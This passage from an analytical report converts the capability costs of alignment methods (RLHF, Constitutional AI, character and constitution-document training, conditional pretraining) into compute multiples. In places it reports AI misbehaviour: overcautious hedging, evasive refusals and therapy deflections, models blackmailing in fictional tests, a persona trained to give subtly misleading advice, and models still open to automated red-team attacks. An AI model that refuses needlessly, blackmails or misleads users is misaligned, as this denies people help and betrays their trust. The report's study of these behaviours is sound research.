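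Human preference is also what RLHF trained the model to achieve, so Davidson and colleagues call it an "overly optimistic" measure. The second group of raters partly answers this objection, because their choices suggest that the model had not just learned the quirks of the people who trained it. However, they were still judging the quality that RLHF had targeted. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the raters and tested them on the remaining fifth. The models predicted the new raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had trained on.

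The evidence supports a gain above 130 in human preference. The figure of 3,900 is an extrapolation, and I would not use it to compare InstructGPT with other methods.

### Gains on public benchmarks

Davidson and colleagues found a gain above 130 on public benchmarks, based on three tests in which the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and the other two test summaries of news articles (CNN/Daily Mail) and Reddit posts (TL;DR). These gains look much less impressive in the full table of scores.

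On TruthfulQA, an automatic grader judged 28.5% of the small InstructGPT's answers both true and informative, against 25.1% for the large GPT-3 and 19.3% for the small one. For truth alone, the small GPT-3 gets 31.2%, the small InstructGPT 29.7% and the large GPT-3 28.4%. By that measure, the small GPT-3, which had no alignment training, beats the large one, which used over 130 times its compute. Human raters judged the small InstructGPT slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, but found small improvements in the larger models. Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores had overstated the gains.

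The summarisation scores measure overlap with reference summaries. The small InstructGPT scored 0.214, and GPT-3 scored 0.197 at 6 billion parameters and 0.196 at 175 billion. More compute had stopped improving GPT-3's score, so a gain above 130 is due more to the flat baseline than to InstructGPT. The table lists the same twelve scores for the news articles and the Reddit posts. This is almost certainly a copying error, which leaves one summarisation result instead of two.

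On many other benchmarks, alignment training made little difference. With examples in the prompt, the largest InstructGPT and GPT-3 scored within two points of each other on tests of sentiment (93.8% and 94.4%), pronoun resolution (78.8% and 79.8%) and answering questions in a conversation (47.0 and 45.4). InstructGPT scored much higher on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another (76.5% and 61.4%). But RTE has only 277 questions, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 68.2%, well above the largest GPT-3.

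### What the losses cost

Ouyang and colleagues found that plain PPO lowered scores on four benchmarks. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and many DROP questions require counting or arithmetic. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, and the fourth benchmark tests French-to-English translation.

PPO-ptx was their attempt to repair this damage. It adds a term to what the model is trained to maximise:

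objective = reward − β × (drift from the supervised model) + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text)

For plain PPO, γ is zero. For PPO-ptx it is 27.8, and training uses eight pretraining examples for every answer the model produces. Each update trains the model to predict ordinary text as well as to earn rewards. Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of a larger β, which holds the model closer to its starting point. Even at 100 times the usual value, scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell considerably. Adding the pretraining text hardly changed how much raters liked the answers.

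The scores below are for models with examples in the prompt, which give the better baseline for measuring losses.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, 1.3B | GPT-3, 6B | GPT-3, 175B | PPO, 175B | PPO-ptx, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 25.4 | 30.1 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD | 58.9 | 62.3 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag | 55.0 | 67.7 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 31.4 | 35.5 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

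Log-linear interpolation converts these into multiples of training compute. The "6B" model is presumably the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, which took 139 petaflop/s-days to train. The largest model took 3,640, about 26 times as much.

On DROP, GPT-3 gained 5.19 points between those two sizes, and the largest PPO-ptx model scored 1.93 points below the largest GPT-3:

cost multiple = 26^(1.93/5.19) ≈ 3.4

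On translation, GPT-3 gained 4.44 points and PPO-ptx lost 3.17:

cost multiple = 26^(3.17/4.44) ≈ 10

On DROP, plain PPO at 175 billion parameters scored below the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3. Going from the 175-billion GPT-3 to the 6-billion one reduces training compute by a factor of 26, and interpolating between 6 and 1.3 billion parameters to match the PPO score adds a further factor of about 2.2. The drop in score is therefore equivalent to reducing training compute by a factor of about 58. On SQuAD and translation, plain PPO at 175 billion parameters scored below even the smallest GPT-3, so only a lower bound on the factor is possible.

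| Benchmark | PPO, with examples | PPO-ptx, with examples | PPO-ptx, without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | cost 58 | cost 3.4 | cost above 130 |
| SQuAD | cost above 130 | about 1 | cost 13 |
| HellaSwag | cost 2.5 | gain 2.3 | gain 2.2 |
| French to English | cost above 130 | cost 10 | cost 34 |

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF is a low-tax technique because PPO-ptx reversed most of the losses. That seems fair in benchmark points, since the largest remaining loss with examples in the prompt is about three points. But the tax on translation is large when measured in training compute, at a multiple of 10.

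The last column shows how much the prompt matters. On DROP, the largest PPO-ptx model scored 15.2 without examples in the prompt, less than the smallest GPT-3, and 33.3 with them. DROP compares the words of an answer with a short target such as "25 to 44", so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when it is right. A few examples show the expected format, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, the column with examples is the better estimate of lost ability.

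All these multiples are rough. One point on the translation test corresponds to a factor of about 2 in compute, and Ouyang and colleagues gave no error bars for it. The costs are probably overestimated, because the largest GPT-3 was undertrained while the 6.7-billion-parameter model had about the right amount of text. The HellaSwag gains rely on extending the line slightly beyond the largest GPT-3.

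The same calculation for the 6-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model gives a smaller alignment tax, about 1.3 on DROP and 2.1 on translation. The tax may have grown with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic's experiments with RLHF covered more sizes and are better evidence.

### Direct compute

Davidson and colleagues' estimate of 0.31% for InstructGPT's direct compute consists of 0.14% for supervised fine-tuning and 0.17% for reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the largest supervised model and 60 for the largest PPO-ptx model. Dividing by the 3,640 for pretraining gives:

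- supervised fine-tuning: 4.9 / 3,640 ≈ 0.13%
- PPO-ptx: 60 / 3,640 ≈ 1.6%

Together they come to about 1.8%, consistent with OpenAI's statement that the procedure used less than 2% of pretraining's compute and data.

The two sources agree on supervised fine-tuning but differ almost tenfold on reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues assumed 256,000 answers of 2,048 tokens each and left out the pretraining text that PPO-ptx mixes in. With eight pretraining examples for every answer, the model processes nine sequences instead of one, which raises their estimate from 0.17% to about 1.5%, close to the other source's figure. The match is partly luck, because most answers were shorter than 2,048 tokens and this count ignores the compute needed to generate and score them. Still, the missing pretraining text is the most likely reason for the gap, and 1.8% is the better figure for InstructGPT.

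The share was probably somewhat higher for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, because OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model at every size. A few percent makes no practical difference to a gain of more than 130-fold or a tenfold loss.

### Usefulness or capability

OpenAI suggested that the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It argued that so little extra training has a limited ability to teach a model anything new.

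In one example, Ouyang and colleagues asked the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments, which is a plausible way to continue a page of exercises. InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 could write French and stories, but it had not learned to treat the prompt as a request. A larger base model trained on the same kind of text might do no better, so preference ratings may rise slowly with compute, which would make the gain multiple very high.

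Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification, while most of OpenAI's customers wanted open-ended writing and ideas. InstructGPT's advantage therefore came partly from training on the kinds of requests that raters judged it on.

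It is still reasonable to count the gain as real, because a customer who types a plain request gets a much better answer without knowing how to write a few-shot prompt. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. For safety testing, it matters little whether fine-tuning creates a dangerous ability or only brings it out. Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators apply the best available enhancements before judging what a model can do.

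But training GPT-3 with 130 times the compute would also have broadened its knowledge and improved its translation, and RLHF did neither. The preference gain is best recorded as a gain in usefulness, separate from the performance tax. Otherwise, a gain equivalent to more than 130 times the compute would appear to cancel a tenfold loss elsewhere, even though a user who needs a translation is still worse off.

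Training on preference ratings can also reinforce unwanted behaviour. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as by declining to predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened partly because their instructions encouraged raters to reward humility, and the reward model then learned to favour hedging.

A later test with checkable answers gave a very different result for the small model than the preference comparison did. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) measured how often models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence, which is a simple form of instruction following.

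| Approximate size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7B | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175B | 38.5% | 35.6% |

On a task that required the model to carry out an instruction correctly, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT performed far worse than the largest GPT-3. Interpolating between the two smaller GPT-3 models gives it a gain multiple of about 1.3. At 6.7 billion parameters, InstructGPT has a cost multiple of about 2, and at 175 billion the difference could be due to chance. The models may not be identical to those in Ouyang and colleagues' paper, because OpenAI gave its customers versions trained slightly differently. Even so, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had a gain multiple above 130 in preference but almost no gain on this task.

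## Helpful-harmless and constitutional training across model sizes

InstructGPT came in only three sizes, too few to tell how its alignment tax changed with scale. Anthropic ran its early alignment experiments on seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced these models and the goal of an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. Each model was trained on 400 billion tokens, so training compute is proportional to parameter count, ranging from 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the smallest model to 1.2 × 10²³ for the largest.

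### Prompting and context distillation

The first method involved no training. Askell and colleagues wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 made-up conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. A base model given this text before a user's question tends to answer in the same manner. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour.

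A long prompt takes up space in the text a model can consider at once, and it costs compute every time someone uses the model. Context distillation avoids this by training a copy of the model to behave as if the prompt were there:

loss = KL(original model's predictions with the prompt ‖ copy's predictions without it)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The original model reads the prompt followed by ordinary text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the copy until it assigns similar probabilities to the same text without the prompt.

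Askell and colleagues checked whether the prompt lowered scores on three tests. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, while in HumanEval and QuixBugs it writes short Python functions. For the two coding tests, they used versions of the models with extra training on Python.

| Test | Smaller models | 13 and 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Small loss | Small loss |
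| HumanEval | Clear loss | Improvement |
| QuixBugs | Clear loss | Improvement |

The prompt seems to confuse small models, which then write worse code. On LAMBADA, context distillation also caused a small loss, and neither loss depended much on model size. The paper only plots these scores, so they show the direction of each multiple but not its size. A multiple for LAMBADA would mean little anyway, because changing the punctuation and spacing of the passages moved the scores much more than the prompt did.

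### Reinforcement learning at seven sizes

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to the same range of sizes. Crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two answers at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the better answer, and in the rest they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

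A preference model, or reward model, trained on both sets supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. The assistants started as context-distilled models, and the distillation used 350 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the pretraining text. Reinforcement learning used about 506,000 prompts, most of them written by a language model. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, one pass over them would be about 0.13% of the pretraining text. Direct compute for the 52-billion-parameter assistant was therefore probably below 1% of pretraining compute. This estimate includes generating and scoring answers but not training the preference model.

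To measure the performance tax, Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests of general knowledge, school science, common sense and reading: MMLU, LAMBADA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TriviaQA and two versions of ARC. When the prompt contained no examples, RLHF lowered the average for small models and raised it for the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. Bai and colleagues put the turning point at about 10 billion parameters. The two large models improved on every test except TriviaQA.

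These averages also appear only on charts. Neighbouring models are about four times apart in compute, so a reader can convert a change in score into compute by comparing it on the chart with the gap between two neighbouring base models. If RLHF lowers the score by a quarter of that gap, the effect is equivalent to dividing training compute by 4^(1/4), or about 1.4. A drop of half the gap is equivalent to dividing it by 2, and a drop of the whole gap to dividing it by 4. The printed results establish only that RLHF is equivalent to a loss of training compute for the small models and a gain for the two largest.

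### What a change of sign means

If a tax turns into a gain as models grow, the aligned models improve faster with compute than the base models. Suppose four times the compute adds 4 points to the base models' score and 6 points to the RLHF models' score, and the two curves cross at 10 billion parameters. At 2.5 billion parameters, the RLHF model is 2 points behind. Since 4^(2/4) = 2, the base recipe could match its score with half the compute, which is a cost multiple of 2. At 40 billion parameters, the RLHF model is 2 points ahead, and the base recipe would need twice the compute to match it, which is a gain multiple of 2.

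A single compute multiple for RLHF, or an average over model sizes, would therefore be misleading. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Extrapolating to larger models than they tested is no safer, because only two of their models were above the turning point.

Part of the loss at small sizes may come from how Bai and colleagues ran the experiment. Nearly all the preference data consisted of answers from 52-billion-parameter models, which are quite unlike what a small model writes. Reinforcement learning was also less stable for small models, and the team trained the large ones for longer. The test format contributed too, because each multiple-choice question listed the answer options, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. This format makes some scores jump suddenly with size, so a straight line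 between two sizes would be a poor estimate of the baseline.

### Gains that a prompt can match

The gain at 13 and 52 billion parameters mostly disappears when both the RLHF and base models have examples in the prompt. RLHF seems to have taught the large models to handle a question without examples, but adding examples to the base model's prompt worked better. Bai and colleagues write that a truly helpful model without examples should match a base model with them, and that theirs were very far from doing so. On TruthfulQA, RLHF closed a bit less than half of that gap.

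Bai and colleagues took models with extra training on Python and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversations, which contained almost no code. Scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, followed the same pattern, falling for small models and rising modestly for large ones. But the 52-billion-parameter Python model, given the helpful-assistant prompt with a couple of coding examples instead of RLHF, did slightly better than the RLHF version.

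| Measure | Baseline | Effect of RLHF at 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven tests | Base model without examples | Gain |
| Average of seven tests | Base model with examples | About 1 |
| HumanEval | Python model without a prompt | Small gain |
| HumanEval | Python model with the assistant prompt | Small cost |
| Loss on Stack Overflow answers | Python model | Cost |

In the last row, the RLHF models were worse at predicting the text of Stack Overflow answers. But text loss is a poor guide to ability after RLHF, and the same models were better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones.

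Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises capabilities and answered "an almost-categorical no" for large models. Their results with examples in the prompt support a multiple close to 1, but only for the abilities tested. The seven benchmarks do not include translation or the two reading-comprehension tests on which plain RLHF did the most damage to InstructGPT. OpenAI's remedy for that damage was to mix pretraining text into reinforcement learning, which Bai and colleagues did not do. They could therefore have missed a similar loss at 52 billion parameters.

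### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI made a similar comparison on a much stronger model. An appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the scores of GPT-4's base model and its RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, but scores on individual exams changed much more.

| Exam | Base model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
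| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| Sommelier theory | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| Medical knowledge (MKSAP) | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| SAT mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| SAT writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Much of the change in these scores could be chance, because the exams are short. The chemistry percentages are consistent with 31 and 38 correct answers out of 60, a difference of seven questions. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed the base model's capability. OpenAI left out the written parts of the exams, where the RLHF model would probably have had an advantage because it can follow instructions.

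OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute or results for a series of model sizes, so nobody outside the company can properly convert the 0.3 points into a gain multiple. If ten times the compute added 10 points to the exam average, 0.3 points would be a gain multiple of 1.07. The evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than "about 1".

RLHF damaged GPT-4's calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 80% probability to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be correct. The base model was close to well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the RLHF model was much worse.

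This loss of calibration has no obvious equivalent in training compute. Finding one would require a smaller base model that is as badly calibrated as the RLHF model. But a smaller base model may know less and still be well calibrated, since it can be unsure about the questions it gets wrong. Cutting GPT-4's training compute would lower its exam scores long before it made its calibration this poor, if it ever did.

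Some of the lost information is still accessible. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) measured the confidence of models trained with human feedback in two ways, by reading the probability the model assigned to its answer and by asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its assigned ones, even after the researchers rescaled the assigned ones to correct for general overconfidence.

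### Constitutional AI

The clearest drawback of harmlessness training in Anthropic's RLHF experiments was reduced helpfulness. When crowdworkers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred models trained only to be helpful over models also trained to be harmless. Earlier in the project, many models recommended therapy whenever users showed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because refusing or deflecting is easier to learn than being helpful.

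The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was milder in larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times the weight in training a preference model, its accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% at 13 million parameters and by 1.5% at 52 billion.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to reduce this conflict by training an assistant to explain its objections instead of evading the question. They also replaced human judgements of harm with a model's own judgements, guided by short written principles that they called a constitution. People still supplied the judgements of helpfulness. Training had two stages, and the first produced better answers through self-criticism:

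1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harm, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It often complies.
2. The researchers' program picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer in that light.
3. The model rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until there are four revisions.

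Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts, then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions and on helpful answers to 135,296 ordinary requests. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The conflict with helpfulness appeared before any training on the revisions. With each revision, a preference model trained on human judgements scored the answers higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness.

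The second stage was reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model then read both answers and one of the principles, and chose the less harmful answer in a multiple-choice format. Its probabilities for the two options became the training label, so a label could be 70% to 30% instead of 100% to 0%. A preference model learned from these labels and the human judgements of helpfulness, and the rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

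In one variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. As a result, it assigned nearly all the probability to one option each time, and assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

Crowdworkers then made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. The paper shows the resulting Elo scores by model size only as points on a chart, but describes the order:

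- Models from the first stage alone were less helpful than both kinds of RLHF model. They were more harmless than the RLHF models trained only for helpfulness, and less harmless than those trained for both.
- The full method produced the most harmless models, at what Bai and colleagues describe as no great cost to helpfulness.
- Step-by-step reasoning in the feedback model made the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

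Some of the constitutional models' advantage over RLHF comes from a change in the instructions to crowdworkers. For this paper, workers had to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The workers who produced the older RLHF data had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion, so the RLHF models learned to give the kind of answer that the new workers marked down. With too much training, the constitutional models became preachy and ended many answers with stock phrases telling users they were valued.

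Bai and colleagues published no before-and-after scores for these models on MMLU, HumanEval or any other general test of capability, so the performance tax of constitutional AI can't be calculated from the paper. The RLHF results make a large loss at 52 billion parameters seem unlikely, because the second stage of constitutional training is nearly the same as RLHF. But they don't measure the effect of fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of revised answers.

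### Pricing a gap in Elo

The paper's measure of helpfulness can still be converted into compute, given some way to tell how much Elo a larger model gains. An Elo gap corresponds to a rate of preference:

share of comparisons won by the better model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Askell and colleagues published the results of head-to-head comparisons between models of different sizes, all with the full assistant prompt. We can convert these results to Elo gaps, where a gap of 100 points means that raters prefer the better model 64% of the time. Dividing the gap between neighbouring sizes by the number of doublings in training compute gives the gain in Elo points per doubling.

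| Models compared | Larger model preferred | Elo gap | Elo per doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197 million and 810 million | 66% | 115 | 57 |
| 810 million and 2.7 billion | 60% | 70 | 40 |
| 2.7 billion and 13 billion | 66% | 115 | 52 |
| 13 billion and 52 billion | 55% | 35 | 17 |

Up to 13 billion parameters, a doubling of compute was worth about 50 points. The conversion is then:

multiple = 2^(Elo gap / Elo per doubling)

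Raters preferred the model with the full prompt to its context-distilled version about 54% of the time at both 13 and 52 billion parameters, a gap of about 28 Elo points. At 13 billion parameters, where each doubling of training compute adds 50 points, making up the lost helpfulness would take about 1.5 times the compute. At 52 billion, where each doubling adds 17 points, it would take about 3 times. Both estimates are shaky because Askell and colleagues call this only weak evidence that distillation did any harm.

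The choice of rate matters a great deal for larger gaps. A gap of 100 points corresponds to a multiple of 4 at the higher rate and about 50 at the lower one. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters were almost equally capable. They suspected that the raters, who had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly, could not see the difference. If so, the lower rate reflects the raters' limits more than the models' abilities, and using it would make almost any loss of helpfulness look equivalent to a very large multiple.

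The rate from one study also does not apply to another. In their RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues found smaller Elo gaps between model sizes than Askell and colleagues had, mainly because they sampled the models' answers differently. *Constitutional AI* then changed both the raters and their instructions. Converting its helpfulness gaps into training compute fairly would require a rate from the same comparisons, which in practice means reading it from the chart.

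Even a precise compute figure would measure helpfulness as raters judged it, not capability. An assistant that declines a borderline question loses Elo even though it may know the answer. Fixing this would require different preference data, and a larger base model would not help.

The harmlessness gain from constitutional training can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of extra compute. Without a prompt or further training, the larger base models in Anthropic's series produced more toxic text than the smaller ones, so extra compute made harmlessness worse.

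### Character training and longer constitutions

Developers have since moved from short lists of principles to long documents about a model's character. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, noted that the document is more than 35,000 tokens long and that Anthropic uses it in training.

The best public figures on capability come from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), an academic version of this approach. The paper used a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, from humorous to malicious. A stronger model answered prompts in character, and the model being trained learned to prefer those answers to its own. That model was then trained on 12,000 texts it had written, a mix of reflections on its character and conversations with itself.

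Maiya and colleagues tested three of the personas on five benchmarks: TruthfulQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, ARC Challenge and MMLU. One persona puts humanity's flourishing first, one is loving, and one is misaligned and gives subtly harmful advice. The averages below come from their scores.

| Model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
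| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.3 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 51.5 |

Their conclusion that character training does not degrade capability, apart from the misaligned persona, is too generous for Llama, where both benign personas lowered all five scores. Most of those drops are within the margin of error, but the HellaSwag losses of 1.6 and 2.2 points are probably real. Qwen's average rose, but its TruthfulQA score fell from about 55% to 48%, while its score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, rose from about 60% to 70%. That ten-point gain suggests that the original model had trouble with the test format.

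With only one size per model family, these changes can't be properly converted into compute multiples. Making up Llama's 2.4-point loss with the flourishing persona would take about 1.8 times the compute if ten times the compute added 10 points to the average, and about 3 times if it added 5. The baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's experiments. Maiya and colleagues started from models that Meta, Alibaba and Google had already trained to follow instructions, so the results leave out any performance lost in that earlier training.

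All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, the range in which Anthropic found in 2022 that alignment training severely reduced performance. Two of them show no loss on average. Small models now train on far more text than Anthropic's did, which may help them keep their performance through alignment training. Maiya and colleagues also used a gentler method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They suggest this as one reason for the small changes.

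Training on the misaligned persona lowered Llama's MMLU score from 67.4% to 53.9%. A drop this large would normally suggest that the model had lost a great deal of knowledge, but it may have kept the knowledge and learned to choose wrong answers, because its constitution called for plausible but misleading advice and many of its training examples were subtly wrong answers. In that case, a compute multiple calculated from the drop would measure the change in the model's behaviour, not in its ability.

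### Teaching the constitution through documents

Anthropic researchers used a constitution differently in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. These documents resemble pretraining text, and the researchers followed them with ordinary fine-tuning on conversations. Training on a large set of the documents reduced a model's rate of blackmail in fictional tests from 65% to 19%.

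The researchers also compared kinds of conversation data. Training on 85 million tokens of situations much like the tests cut misbehaviour to about 1%. Training on 3 million tokens in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement with a 28-fold reduction in training text.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a similar document stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Training on 41 million tokens of documents and then fine-tuning reduced misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. With the documents, one of the models also needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same result.

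Even for a model pretrained on only one trillion tokens, training on another 41 million would add just 0.004% to the training compute, not counting what other models used to write the documents. The performance tax is harder to estimate, because the headline results of both projects are rates of misbehaviour, which can't be converted into a compute multiple, and they come without benchmark scores that would show whether other abilities changed.

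A low tax is also worth little if the safety gain does not last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gain persisted through later reinforcement learning. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, and cites a study in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear after a model learned to reason at length. Measuring the tax right after the document stage could therefore count a safety gain that later training removes.

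Newer training recipes make the tax harder to isolate. The recipe in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) first trains the model on documents about a constitution. It then uses a modern form of context distillation, in which a model answers questions with the constitution in its context, and the constitution is removed for training. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning, with another model judging each answer against the rules. The last two stages also include mathematics and programming problems. These may protect or even improve the model's skills, so comparing the model before and after this training would mix their effect with the constitution's. A better baseline would be a model trained on the same problems without the constitution.

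*Constitutional adapters* (2026) includes roughly this kind of control. The researchers built one set of training texts from Claude's constitution and another from a fictional handbook about careful work, which has a similar structure and tone but contains nothing about ethics, honesty, harm or AI. Running the same capability tests on models trained on each set would show how the constitution's content affects capability, separately from the effect of training on synthetic text.

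## Human feedback and aligned text during pretraining

RLHF begins after a base model has learned to imitate its training text, including any insults and leaked phone numbers. A developer can also intervene earlier, during pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests how much safer this makes a model and how it affects capability.

### Conditional training and its rivals

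The method needs a scorer, a program that rates how acceptable a piece of text is. It rates every segment of the training data, meaning each sentence of prose or line of code. The scorer stands in for human judgement, since nobody could read billions of words. Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining, which teaches a model to predict all text alike, with five alternatives:

- Filtering discards documents with a low average score. The model reads the remaining ones more than once, so the amount of training stays the same.
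- Conditional training keeps all the text and labels each segment as good or bad.
- Unlikelihood training treats good segments as usual but lowers the probability of the tokens in bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression gives each segment a weight that rises exponentially with its score.
- Advantage-weighted regression bases the weight on how far the score exceeds the model's own estimate of it.

Conditional training changes only what the model has to predict:

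ordinary objective = log P(segment 1, segment 2, …)

conditional objective = log P(label 1, segment 1, label 2, segment 2, …)

The labels are two new tokens, a good one for segments that score above a threshold and a bad one for the rest. The model learns which kind of text tends to follow each label. To generate text, the researchers start the prompt with the good label and block the model from producing the bad one. The model can still learn facts and grammar from bad text, but the good label makes it less likely to write similar text. Korbak and colleagues left about 1% of the sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved capability.

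They applied each method to three tasks:

- For toxicity, a classifier called Detoxify estimated how likely each sentence was to be offensive.
- For privacy, a detector counted personal details such as names, email addresses and credit card numbers.
- For code style, a checker counted violations of PEP8, the standard style guide for Python.

Every model used the 124-million-parameter architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2 small and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Training each one took about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute.

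Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the models' text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It was also the only feedback method that no other beat on both safety and capability in any of the three tasks. However, the models remained vulnerable to determined attackers. Over ten rounds of automated attacks, the prompts kept getting better at provoking bad output, without levelling off.

### What the models could still do

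Korbak and colleagues measured general capability mainly by comparing each model with GPT-3, or with OpenAI's Codex for the code task. They collected 4,096 short texts written by GPT-3 and calculated:

divergence = average of log(GPT-3's probability of the text / the model's probability of the text)

A lower divergence means the model better predicts what GPT-3 writes. GPT-3's probabilities are the same in every comparison, so the gap in divergence between two models equals the gap in their loss on GPT-3's text. The divergences would therefore work well for loss matching, but the paper shows them only on charts.

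The paper does report scores for GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on eight of these tasks and repeated this three times.

| Training method | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, privacy models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
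| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training scored 0.7 points lower on one task and 0.4 higher on the other. Scores varied by about as much across repeated fine-tuning runs of the same model, so either difference could be noise.

The results for code were less favourable. On HumanEval, ordinary training did better than most of the feedback methods, including conditional training. Only filtering matched ordinary training, and only when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Measured by divergence, however, filtering had one of the largest capability losses on the code task. A compute multiple for filtering could therefore be close to 1 or well above it, depending on the measure.

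### A bound from a single model size

These models are all the same size and were trained on the same amount of text, so the baseline provides only one point on a scaling curve, which is not enough to determine the curve's steepness. Results from another source for models of different sizes could provide an estimate, but those models would need similar pretraining text and the same GLUE fine-tuning.

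The nearest substitute is a pair of extra baselines from Korbak and colleagues, both with the same 124-million-parameter architecture. A model with no pretraining scored 53.4, and OpenAI's GPT-2 small scored 76.0. These baselines vary the amount of training text instead of the model's size, but they give rough bounds on the training compute lost to conditional training in the toxicity task.

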